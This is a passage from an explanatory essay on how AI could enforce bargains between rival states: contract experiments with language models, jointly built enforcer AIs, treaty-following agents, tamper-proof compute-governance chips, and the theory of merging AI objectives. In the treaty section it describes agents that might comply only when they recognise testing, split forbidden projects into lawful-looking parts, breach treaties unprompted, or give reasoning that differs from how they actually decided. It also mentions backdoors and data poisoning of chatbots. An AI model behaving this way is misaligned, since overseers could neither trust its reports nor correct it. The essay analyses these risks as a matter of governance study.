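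Learners that took into account how their behavior would change what the opponent learned did much better. With well-chosen settings, they averaged about 29 points in a game where mutual cooperation was worth 30 and mutual defection 10.

The same learners struggled in the game of chicken, where two drivers speed toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each learner tried to force the other to give way, and in some versions neither did, which was the worst outcome for both. This is a bargaining failure, because players in chicken have to settle who gives way, whereas the Prisoner's Dilemma has an obvious deal to enforce.

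Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained neural networks to use the similarity number in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, they first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents, which taught it to cooperate with the copy and defect against the others. These networks cooperated almost fully at first, but quickly became less cooperative when they trained against each other. In 26 of the 28 runs, they reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff across all 28 was −2.77, on a scale where mutual defection gives −5 and full cooperation −1. Developers who want this kind of cooperation would probably have to train for it deliberately.

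### Contracts and mediators

AI agents can also cooperate without seeing each other's code if something else enforces their agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told each to maximize its own points. Without such enforcement, the five newer models defected almost every time. The oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

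In one variant, the players could sign a contract that moved points between them depending on what each did. With the payoffs used above, a fine of 2 points given to the other player would be enough, because defecting against a cooperator would then bring 1 instead of 3, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. In another variant, players could let a mediator choose their moves, following a published plan that depended on which players had delegated to it. The models themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use.

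The table shows average scores, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models scored better.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
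| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models did not share the gains from contracts evenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would get if everyone cooperated, and it could only do this at other players' expense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, though its results varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues described it as sometimes "overly nice".

The models mostly justified their choices by citing their own payoffs, so even selfish AI agents seem willing to use an enforcer when they have one. But they were playing for points, and their behavior in a game is weak evidence of what they would do with a country's survival at stake. The contracts were also binding only because the software running the game made the payments and neither player could tamper with that software. Rival states would first have to build something that could enforce their agreements in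 the same way.

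## What forms could an AI that enforces a bargain take?

Researchers have proposed three ways to give rival states the kind of enforcement that software provided in the contract experiments. The states could build an AI together and give it the means to enforce their bargain. Each could keep its own AI agents but train them to refuse orders that would breach a treaty. Or they could build the rules into the computer chips that run advanced AI.

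To compare the designs, suppose A and B are racing to build more powerful AI, and both think the race is dangerous. They agree that neither will use more than 10²⁷ operations to train any one model. An operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic, and the figure is only illustrative. Each would still gain by secretly training a larger model. The chips have two columns in the table because they could either report on a training run or stop it.

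| | Jointly built enforcer | Treaty-following agents | Chips that report | Chips that block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it control? | Whatever the rivals hand over, from data centers to weapons | Only the agents' own actions | Nothing, but it supplies evidence | What the chips will compute |
| What must each side trust? | The build, and that the other side held nothing back | That the other side's agents work as agreed and do all the relevant work | The chips, and that the other side has no large secret stock of ordinary ones | The same, and that nobody can unlock the chips |
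| What happens on a breach? | The enforcer stops or punishes it | The agents refuse to take part | The other states retaliate | The chips stop the run |
| Who can amend the rules? | Whoever the founders chose, possibly nobody | The member states, by changing the treaty | The member states, by agreement | The states whose signatures the chips require |

### Building the enforcer together

The procedure for the first design, secure joint construction, goes back to Tim Freeman and Dai. In Dai's description, the two sides' AIs exchange proposals until they agree on how a new AI should make decisions. They then build it together, each monitoring the work to make sure the new AI will decide that way. Finally, both transfer all their resources to it and shut down.

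A therefore only has to check the new AI, which is the advantage Dai also saw in merging. B's old AI can stay secret or be too complicated for A to analyze, because it is about to shut down.

Vladimir Slepnev, who found the argument that two FairBots cooperate, worried that an informal description could hide mistakes. Slepnev asked for two simple programs that someone could write in Python that day, without any trick that relies on comparing source code. Dai replied with a small game in which a construction service receives one program text from each player and builds a machine for each distinct text. Each player can then transfer its resources to a machine, which makes that player's move in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

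Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if everyone has submitted it and transferred their resources, and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, each gets 2. If B submits a different program or keeps its resources, the machine defects on A's behalf, and B gets 0 at best. Neither player gains by backing out. Transferring first doesn't leave A defenseless, because the machine will use A's resources to protect A.

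This only partly meets Slepnev's request. The two texts must still match exactly, although that is easy for players who have just negotiated the text. A bigger problem is that the game assumes a service that always builds the right machine and can tell whether each player has transferred everything. Real rivals would have to create such a service themselves. B might sabotage the new AI, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that partners could place backdoors in infrastructure they develop together. B might also hold back some weapons or a copy of its old AI.

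A and B could give the new AI only the authority it needs to enforce the training cap at the large data centers they know of. It could monitor each one and cut the electricity to any run that passes 10²⁷ operations. But the AI couldn't stop a run in a data center that B had hidden. It would need inspectors to find the site and, if B turned them away, some way to force B to comply.

### An AI that holds the weapons

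*Freeing Thucydides* argues for an enforcer with that kind of power. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when one state is rising and another is declining, which Powell's model explains as a commitment problem. The essay argues that an AI in control of weapons could detect and punish cheating, with strong guarantees that it would keep following the same rules. States could then stop spending on their militaries, since none would need to fear attack from the others.

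The essay also calls for an enforcer that can receive private information safely and check it. This would help address private information, Fearon's other explanation for war. For example, Japan could have shown its 1904 war plans to a jointly built AI that reported only each side's chance of winning and then erased what it had read, whereas a human mediator could only have promised to keep the plans secret.

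The essay considers several reasons such a deal might fail, including that the rivals want incompatible things. It argues that even then both should prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a destructive fight, as in Dai's die example. The exception is a side that values the other's losses for their own sake, because it would see some of the war's destruction as a benefit. The essay calls this case contrived. That may be true of AIs, but some human leaders have wanted to destroy an enemy badly enough to accept heavy losses to do it.

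Another obstacle is that leaders may not trust an AI with so much power. According to the essay, this should matter less as AI takes over more of the work of armies and economies, because leaders would already rely on their own AIs, which would explain why a deal was better than the alternative. But A's leader has reason to trust A's own AI because A built it to serve A. The enforcer is a different system, which B also helped to build. The leader's trust in A's AI is a reason to trust the enforcer only if A's AI can check the enforcer, so the argument still depends on verification. It also depends on A's AI being honest, which the leader may no longer be able to judge.

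The essay's precedents, the American federation and the European Union, are weaker than they seem. Neither involved heavily armed rivals handing their weapons to a common enforcer. The American states had recently been allies in a war, and they kept their own militias after they joined. Federation also did not end the danger of war between them. Eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, and it took four years of civil war to bring them back. The members of the European Union gave up parts of their sovereignty but kept their armies, and the United Kingdom left peacefully in 2020.

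The European example better supports another claim in the essay, that states could reach a settlement through a series of smaller agreements. European states transferred powers one area at a time over several decades. According to the essay, agreements enforced by AI would likely expand in a similar way but perhaps much faster, because each further deal is easier to make once states have a reliable enforcer. A training cap could be one of the first such agreements.

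If A and B gave all their weapons to an enforcer that worked as intended, neither would threaten the other, and the security dilemma between them would end. But both would be vulnerable to the enforcer. A mistake in its rules could leave both unable to resist it, and a hidden backdoor could leave A at B's mercy. The deal might still pass the essay's test of being better than the alternative, but much more easily if war is imminent than if the rivals could keep competing peacefully.

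The founders would also have to decide who could change the rules. Suppose better training methods later made it possible to build a dangerous model with only 10²⁶ operations. If A and B both had to approve any change, B could block a lower cap that A considers urgent. If nobody could change the rules, the old cap would stay in place even though it would allow dangerous models, which is one form of lock-in. If A alone could change the rules, B would have little reason to join.

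### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

States would give up much less under the proposal in *Treaty-Following AI*. Each would keep its own AI agents, which would have no power over the other states. The agents would refuse only orders that breach a designated agreement, called an "AI-guiding treaty".

Without such a limit, AI agents might make treaties less credible than they are now. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and they may fear prosecution if the political mood changes. An AI agent loyal only to its government has none of these restraints. It might even breach a treaty without orders, to help its government. Other states could not tell whether the government had ordered the breach and would probably assume it had. *Treaty-Following AI* calls such agents henchmen, and cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much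 more often than people did.

In the simplest design in the article, an agent writes out its reasoning before it accepts a goal or takes an action:

1. It looks for ways in which the goal or plan might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and considers the plausible interpretations.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other sources, such as the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty.
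4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach. If the risk is higher than the treaty allows, it refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative.

A full legal analysis of every action would take a lot of time and resources, so agents might do one only when an action looked doubtful, much as people consult a lawyer.

Under the training cap, B's agents would refuse an order to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations. An official might then order three runs of 10²⁷ operations each, with the second and third each starting where the previous one stopped. The agents would have to decide whether these counted as one run or three.

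By default, the agents would apply the rules international lawyers already use, set down in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. An interpreter reads a treaty's words in their ordinary meaning and in context, and considers the treaty's object and purpose. If the treaty explains that the cap exists to prevent the training of very powerful models, the agents have good reason to count the three runs as one. If it only gives a number, they could reasonably conclude that the order is lawful. *Treaty-Following AI* therefore recommends that states spell out their aims. Because AI agents can read very long documents, states could also write much more detailed treaties than usual, closing loopholes they foresee and including rules for technologies that don't exist yet.

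No treaty can cover every case, so the states might also appoint a tribunal whose rulings all the agents must follow. It could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, including the three consecutive runs. Better drafting can't remove all ambiguity, and when a text has several defensible meanings, government lawyers tend to choose the one that suits their government. States would probably want their agents to do the same. If B's agents read "run" more narrowly than A's agents do, B can train larger models without openly breaking the agreement. A tribunal could settle the meaning for both, although its rulings might gradually move away from what the states intended.

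Under the Vienna rules, interpreters must also consider how the member states have applied the treaty in practice. A state could try to influence other states' agents by spreading false reports of that practice. *Treaty-Following AI* gives the example of the Pravda network, a collection of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. The agents would be safer if they relied only on an authenticated record that all the states maintained.

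### Who answers for an agent's breach?

International law does not clearly make a state responsible for everything its AI agents do. This could leave a victim without a legal remedy. An agent might also use this gap to conclude that the treaty doesn't apply to it, on the grounds that it has not signed the treaty and is not legally an official of any state that has.

The states could close the loophole with a clause that lists the agents covered and makes each state responsible for what its agents do. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that this is better than making AI agents legal persons under international law, which would blur the state's own responsibility. It also argues that existing law supports the idea. A state can be responsible for the actions of others if it has effective control over them, and a government instructs its AI agents, supplies their computing power and can switch them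 off.

Even if the law were clear, the agents might not be reliable enough. In the 2025 Jessup competition, where law students argue an imaginary international case, anonymous submissions written by AI received average to superior scores. The judges thought they were well organized but weaker on legal substance. An agent's written reasoning may also differ from how it reached its answer. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that language models could describe the correct method for identifying a rule of customary international law and give plausible answers, but had not used that method.

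Even agents that excelled at legal reasoning would pose other problems. An agent might follow the treaty only when it recognized that someone was testing it. A team of agents could divide a forbidden project into parts that each looked lawful. Developers would also have to train every new generation of agents to follow the treaty, and the other states would have to check each generation. The article concludes that current agents are too unreliable for this role, but it is written with more capable ones in mind.

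The more basic weakness is that the design constrains only agents trained to follow the treaty. B's engineers could start the oversized run themselves or use an AI without that training. This would be harder if B's research depended on its treaty-following agents, so the commitment might become stronger as governments rely more on AI. B could also withdraw. Treaties often let members leave after giving notice, and an agent that follows the treaty would follow that clause too. Once B had lawfully left, its agents could start the run. The design can therefore stop a government from cheating only while it remains a member, and the terms of withdrawal determine how long it must stay.

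### Chips that report on a training run

The third design relies on hardware rather than on an AI's interpretation of a rule. Training a leading model requires large numbers of specialized chips, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealing each chip, or a small group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could read everything that passes between them. It would sign its reports with a secret key so other states could check where they came from. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the key, and it could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses inside it.

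*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes these devices as conceptual, and building ones that could withstand a determined government might take years. But some of the parts already exist. Some chips on sale can encrypt the data they process and produce attestation, technical evidence of the software or model a machine is running.

Under the training cap, each guarantee processor would record how much computation its chip had contributed to a training run. The processors would combine their records into one signed statement that the whole run had used fewer than 10²⁷ operations. A could check the statement without learning the exact number of operations, the training data or anything else about how B built its model. This matters because states often won't accept inspections that reveal valuable secrets. The processors could also certify that a particular set of chips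 had never trained a model above the cap.

In the version that only verifies, B could still train a larger model on these chips. B would then be unable to produce the required statement, and A would have to decide how to respond. The most obvious response would be to stop observing the cap too.

Both sides would have to trust the devices. Spies or manufacturers might have planted weaknesses in them, and outside reviewers could miss a flaw even in an open design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that rival blocs could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. If they can't work together that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. Each bloc could then rely on its own processor to catch tampering by the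 other, although both would still have to trust the enclosure.

Inspectors would also need to check that factories followed the design. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart and testing a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand. If B had compromised 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample would include at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 5,000, it rises above 99%. Large-scale cheating would therefore be hard to hide, but a few altered devices could easily go undetected. Those few would be of little use for training a huge model, although even one might be enough to steal an existing model.

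B could avoid the system by training on ordinary chips. States would therefore have to monitor chip factories, keep a register of powerful chips and look for secret data centers. A cap on operations also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same computation. The states would have to keep lowering the cap or accept that models will improve.

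### Chips that block a forbidden run

The guarantee processors could also enforce the cap by stopping any run that reached 10²⁷ operations. This would work better than the other designs if B's government changed or wanted to leave the agreement, because B couldn't order its chips to ignore the cap. It would have to manufacture new chips without guarantee processors, which would take time and give A a chance to notice and respond.

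The states would still need a way to change the rules. In Aarne and Petrie's basic plan, the chips accept new rules only if every member of a small group of states or blocs has signed them, so each member has a veto. The rules also expire after a fixed time, such as three months, and the chips then stop working until their owner installs the next version. Without this expiry date, B could keep the old cap by never installing an update that lowered it.

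But the expiry date also lets any approver threaten to shut down everyone's chips, by refusing to sign the next update, unless the others give in to its demands. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting some of the approvers extend the existing rules while negotiations continue. If one signature is enough for this, B can agree to a lower cap in public and then secretly extend the old one for its own data centers. If there are three approvers and an extension needs two signatures, B can't do this alone, but any two approvers can withhold their signatures to put pressure on the third. No voting rule removes both dangers, so the states would have to decide which one to accept.

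Another danger is that B finds a flaw that lets it unlock its own chips in large numbers. B could then train models of any size while A's chips still enforced the cap, and could even veto an update that would release A from it. Aarne and Petrie think the risk of such a one-sided failure might make this version unacceptable to major states.

### Which version would last longer?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a state would gain by cheating. Let a lasting agreement be worth 1 to each side, and let losing the race or suffering a catastrophe be worth 0. Winning the race is worth W. If the agreement collapses, the race ends in catastrophe with probability c, and otherwise the state that cheated first wins with probability p. Cheating pays if

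W(1 − c)p > 1.

If a state values winning at 1.5 and expects a 10% chance of catastrophe, it gains by cheating only if p, its chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. If it values winning at 2, the threshold drops to about 56%, so even a small advantage from cheating first would be tempting. A greater danger of catastrophe makes the agreement more stable. Once the chance of catastrophe, c, is above 1 − 1/W, where W is the value of winning, a state gains nothing by cheating even if it is certain to win if there is no catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/W, but that is correct only when W is 2.

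In the model, chips that only report cheating might support a more durable agreement than chips that block it. When A discovers that B has cheated, it can use its own unrestricted chips at once, so B gains little by going first and p stays close to one half. If A's chips enforce the cap, A must first find a way to unlock them, and B may build a large lead in the meantime. But a reporting system can collapse very suddenly, because both sides already have all the chips they need for an unrestrained race. Blocking would also be better if a few hours of cheating could decide the race, which Aarne and Petrie considered implausible in 2025.

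These conclusions assume the two sides are evenly matched. If B is already well ahead, it might have an 80% chance of winning an open race, even if A detects any cheating immediately. With the first set of numbers above, B would then do better to leave the agreement, whichever kind of chip it used. B might also think catastrophe is much less likely than A does. Better verification can reduce the advantage of cheating first, but it can't remove B's existing lead.

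The designs could also work together. Guarantee processors could certify that B's agents are the same treaty-following model that A has tested, which would address one of the main weaknesses of relying on such a model. They could also show that nobody had replaced a jointly built enforcer after both sides approved it. A would still need to know that the approved model would keep to the bargain in untested situations.

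## What does it mean to merge two AIs' objectives?

The designs described so far enforce a bargain between sides that still want different things. Merging would instead replace both sides' AIs with one AI that pursues a compromise objective, leaving no rival AI that could cheat. Whether this can work depends on what an AI's objective is and whether two objectives can be combined.

### Trading or merging

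Dai argued for merging on the grounds that two AIs would have to check their successor only once, whereas merged companies keep paying agency costs, the expense of making sure that managers and staff serve the owners. Trade requires haggling and enforcement, and the parties also miss some good deals when each knows things that the other doesn't.

Dai thought that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a single agent, to gain as much as possible from cooperation. But the saving depends on that one check being right, because two AIs that have handed over everything and shut down can't dismiss their successor the way a company can dismiss a manager who turns out to be working for a competitor.

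### Why the compromise is a weighted sum

A policy is a plan for what an AI will do in every situation. It is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. Parties who settle for any other policy pass up a change that would help at least one of them and hurt none.

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, the objective of a merged AI has to take the form

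w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the parties' utility functions and the weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each party counts. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the conditions. One is that the parties and the merged AI all follow expected utility theory, so each ranks risky prospects by the average utility of their outcomes. This requires, among other things, that adding the same chance of some third prospect to two others never changes which of them is better.

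The other condition is that the merged AI respects unanimity. If every party thinks one prospect is at least as good as another, the AI must rank it at least as high, and if at least one party thinks it is better, the AI must rank it higher. The parties must also agree on how likely each outcome is.

To prove this, set each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, and let the AI assign 0 to the case where both get their worst. Consider a deal worth a to A and b to B.

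1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives both parties their part of the deal and tails gives both their worst outcome. In the second, heads gives A its part and B its worst outcome, and tails does the reverse.
2. Either way, each party has an even chance of getting its part of the deal. Neither party prefers one toss to the other, so the AI must be indifferent too.
3. The value of the whole deal to the AI is therefore the value of A's part alone plus the value of B's part alone.
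4. An outcome worth a to A is as good for A as a probability a of its best outcome. A's part alone is therefore worth a times some fixed number, which is A's weight. The same holds for B, so the deal is worth w₁a + w₂b.

Some philosophers reject step 2 because the second toss always leaves one party with its worst outcome while the other does better. This objection matters for a theory of justice, but less for rivals who each care only about their own prospects.

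### What a weighted sum leaves open

Multiplying every number in an agent's utility function by the same positive amount doesn't change the preferences it represents. Suppose a merged AI can build either a port, worth 5 to A and nothing to B, or a dam, worth 3 to B and nothing to A. If it gives the two utility functions equal weight, it builds the port. If B doubles every number on its scale, the dam counts for 6 and the AI builds the dam instead, even though B's preferences haven't changed. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until the parties agree on a scale, and choosing the scale and the weights is itself a bargaining problem.

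Even after the parties agree, an AI that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities may ignore one of them completely. Suppose the AI has 100 units of energy, and each unit adds 1 to A's utility or 0.5 to B's, because B's goal is harder to satisfy. With equal weights, A gets all 100 units. If a discovery then triples B's gain per unit to 1.5, B gets everything. The parties can't fully adjust the weights for this in advance, because they don't know which goal will turn out to be easier to satisfy. The problem is milder if each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, since the AI then has a reason to divide the energy between them.

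A weighted sum also cannot pick out the die roll that Dai proposed in place of a war, where B submits on nine faces out of ten. Suppose control of B is worth 1 to A, and independence is worth 1 to B. The AI will always hand B over if A's weight is even slightly larger, and always leave B free if B's is. If the weights are equal, every lottery scores the same, so the AI has no reason to choose the one the parties agreed on. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, lists this as an unsolved problem and suggests altering the utility functions very slightly so that the chosen bargain scores highest.

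### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result changes if the parties have different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20, and no cake at 0. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

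If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this plan before they see the cake, because it is in effect a bet that each expects to win.

Critch and Russell proved that no robot can achieve this by looking at the cake and then maximizing a weighted sum with fixed weights. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its color. Above two thirds she gets all of it, and below one third she gets none.

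The weights need to change as the AI makes observations. In Critch's general result, the AI uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It also multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that the party assigned to what the AI has since observed. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so they can be rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A thinks an event has a probability of 0.9 while B thinks it is 0.5.

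| | A's weight × probability | B's weight × probability | A's new weight | B's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

If five independent events of this kind all happen, A's weight rises to about 0.95. By then B has lost nearly all its influence over the AI, even though neither side may have cared about those events. If both sides have the same beliefs, they assign the same probability to whatever happens, so the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's formula applies.

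Dai's 2008 message gave a different rule in a closing note for specialists: average the parties' beliefs, average their utilities, and maximize the result. In the cake example, a robot that followed this rule with equal weights would see the color, split the cake and leave each party with 20. Given their own beliefs, Alice and Bob would both expect to do better under Critch's rule.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the rule on a small simulated grid with two goals. The first party wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would work. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that moves failed 20% of the time. When every move worked, the agent headed for goal 2 at first, then turned around and went to goal 1 after eight successes in a row. Under the second party's beliefs,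 such a streak had a probability of only about 17% (0.8⁸). When moves could fail, the first move failed. The first party had thought that impossible, so its weight fell to zero and never recovered.

Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing party would expect to get at each step. In the first case, the second party's expectations stayed high until the agent turned around, then fell sharply. A party in that position may be tempted to quit. This is the commitment problem again, because the party, like country A after a bad roll of the die, agreed to a fair gamble and would now gain by going back on it. If the old AIs have shut down and given up their resources, they can't quit. But the governments behind them still exist, and Critch and Russell left to later work the control those governments might keep over the system.

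The rule also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. But rival states may disagree because one has better spies. If B suspects that A's 90% estimate is based on secret evidence, B shouldn't take the bet until it has seen that evidence. Critch suggests that B might give up some of its weight in exchange for the information, but gives no procedure for such a trade. The parties may also have reasons to misstate their beliefs and utilities, and the theorem provides no way to prevent this.

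### Agents that choose their whole policy in advance

In response to Critch's result, Dai suggested that AIs capable of merging would use a decision theory that is "closed under" merging, meaning that two agents that use it would merge into a third that also uses it. Dai suspected that updateless decision theory might already have this property. An ordinary agent updates its beliefs as it learns, then chooses the action it now thinks is best. An updateless agent chooses an entire policy at the start, based on its original beliefs, and then follows it.

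The cake example shows why this might work. With equal weights, the policy of giving a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob scores 0.5 × 27 + 0.5 × 27 = 27 at the start, while always splitting the cake scores 20. A robot that chooses its policy at the start therefore chooses the bet and never has to change the weights. Critch's proof begins from a similar fact, that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximizes some fixed weighted sum of the utilities the parties expect at the start. The two accounts therefore lead to the same behavior, but Dai's has the advantage of giving the merged agent one stable objective. It doesn't reduce the temptation to quit, because Alice and Bob still learn who lost.

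Dai made an exception for logical uncertainty, which concerns facts that an agent could in principle work out but hasn't yet, such as a distant digit of pi. An updateless agent has to judge policies by its starting beliefs, and it isn't clear what it should initially believe about questions that more thinking would answer. Dai's November 2025 list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, still includes the interaction between bargaining and logical uncertainty.

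### Does a neural network have an objective to merge?

All of this mathematics assumes that somebody can write down the AIs' utility functions. When Dai raised the subject again in a later online discussion, critics objected that an AI may behave as if it were maximizing something without having a separate component that represents what it maximizes. Its preferences could be spread through the same network that stores its knowledge and skills. On this view, the claim that AIs could merge their utility functions is not much more plausible than the claim that humans could.

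Dai answered that the AIs would only need to find the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes, not write their utility functions as formulas. A new AI could then run both AIs' parts and optimize a weighted average of their outputs. Dai conceded that setting the weights would probably require the AIs to understand what is inside those parts, since the raw outputs have arbitrary scales.

Dai also argued that competition could favor AIs that can merge. Even if some AIs' objectives can't be separated from their other parts, other AIs that are nearly as capable would have separable objectives. Those AIs could merge with each other, coordinate better and outcompete the rest. More generally, AI designers can explore many more kinds of minds than biological evolution has, and some of those minds should be much better at coordinating. One critic doubted that cooperation always wins such contests,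 because in evolution a freeloader often does better than a cooperator. Dai replied that the argument was about cooperation with a mechanism that makes it mutual.

The competitive argument may be right about the long run, but it doesn't much help two governments that want a deal between the AIs they already have. It also depends on developers letting their AIs merge, and a developer who wants to keep an AI corrigible may not allow that.

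AIs without utility functions could still negotiate over how a successor should behave and build it together, as parents with different values raise a child. But they couldn't rely on Harsanyi's and Critch's results, which describe the form a good compromise takes. They would have to specify the successor's behavior case by case or train it on examples, and then check that it had learned what they meant.

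### What engineers can combine today

Developers already do something they call model merging. They start from one base model, train two copies for different purposes, and average the changes that training made to the network's weights. (These are the numbers inside the network, not the weights on the parties' utilities.) If the base model has weights θ and the two copies have θ₁ and θ₂, the merged model has

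θ + α(θ₁ − θ) + (1 − α)(θ₂ − θ),

where α is the first copy's share. The method is cheap because nobody has to train the merged model, but the results can be poor.

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, merged a mathematics specialist with a programming specialist. As the programming specialist's share grew, the score on a mathematics test fell from about 85 to below 50, and no mixture came close to matching both specialists. They also merged a model that reasons at length with one that answers briefly, hoping that users could choose between the two styles, but the merged model mostly used the style of whichever parent had the larger share, regardless of what the user asked for. A party to a merger would most fear this kind of takeover by the other side.

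The merges worked much better when each specialist also trained on some of the other's material, for example 70% its own and 30% the other's. Kim and colleagues got further gains by merging repeatedly and starting each new round of training from the merged model. Their explanation is that specialists trained apart drift into distant regions of the space of possible weights, so averaging them gives weights that lie in neither region. If rivals built their AIs in secret and from different base models, the AIs' weights would be much further apart. If the networks had different structures, they would have no matching weights to average.

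Other methods try to resolve conflicts between the parent models one parameter at a time. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one such method, TIES-Merging, can help when two models have learned conflicting values, because it keeps the dominant signal in each parameter. Between rivals, that would let the stronger side win each conflict. The survey also reports that mixtures of models trained on human feedback often score higher than either parent on combined measures of human preferences. This is weak evidence of a fair compromise, because a combined measure can rise while one party loses.

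The closest work to Dai's proposal merges value models, which predict how well an unfinished text will turn out by some standard and steer another model as it writes. *Merge and Guide* (2025) found that merging two value models with different objectives works and comes close to averaging their predictions, which is roughly what Dai had in mind for two AIs' evaluators. But both value models came from the same starting model, and their developers built them as separate components from the beginning. The critics doubted whether anyone could extract such a component from an AI that wasn't built with a separate one.

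It is also unclear how far these findings apply to AI agents. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives a numerical reward. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) notes that theories of why merging works mostly cover models trained to imitate examples, and that researchers have done little work on merging models trained by reinforcement learning.

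Instead of merging finished models, developers can add several rewards together and train one model on the total. This looks more like Harsanyi's weighted sum and has the same scaling problem. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting symbolic music into computer programs, notes that the reward that varies most can dominate the total, even if the others have substantial weight. *MO-GRPO* (2025) normalizes the rewards to prevent this, but the resulting scale still isn't neutral. If developers divide each reward by how much it varies across the model's own answers, the exchange rate between the goals depends on how the model behaves at that stage of training.

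Lowering a goal's weight can also have little effect when that goal is easier to satisfy than the others. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it for answering correctly and for staying under a length limit. The length limit was much easier to meet. When they cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers on a hard competition test changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Similarly, a government that bargained the weight on its rival's goals down from 1 to 0.5 might gain almost nothing.

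Liu and colleagues got better results by giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct. With their training method, accuracy on the same test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, and changes to the weights had more predictable effects. A developer who cares most about correct answers can accept the extra length. Between rivals, the same rule would count B's goal only where the AI has already satisfied A's, so B would have little reason to sign the agreement.

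In all these experiments, one developer owned both objectives, could score them by computer, and could start again if the mixture turned out badly. Two rival AIs would have aims that nobody has written down. Also, a model trained on the sum of two rewards may not end up pursuing that sum. With present techniques, rivals could start from a common base model and train it together on rewards they both accept, but this would create a new AI rather than merge the ones they have.

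## How would the parties settle the terms of the compromise?

Even with perfect enforcement, the parties would still have to agree on terms. Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows a wide range of bargains, and a merged AI can give each side's goals whatever weight its makers choose. Both sides may prefer any of these bargains to no bargain but disagree about which to choose.

### Dividing a resource by formula

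Suppose A and B have to divide a resource. A gets a share x, which gives it a utility of x. B gets the rest, which gives it a utility of √(1 − x), so a quarter of the resource gives B half as much utility as the whole. Without a deal, both get a utility of 0. Economists call this no-deal outcome the disagreement point.

Every split is Pareto-optimal, since a larger share for A means a smaller one for B. Every split that gives both sides something is also better for both than no deal. In 1950 John Nash, after whom Nash equilibrium is named, proposed four conditions that a rule for choosing among such deals should meet:

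- The deal is Pareto-optimal.
- If the parties are in interchangeable positions, they get equal utility.
- Changing the scale on which a party's utility is measured doesn't change the deal.
- Ruling out deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway doesn't change the deal.

Nash proved that the only rule meeting all four is to maximize the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Here the product is x√(1 − x), which is largest when x is 2/3, so A gets about 0.67 of the resource.

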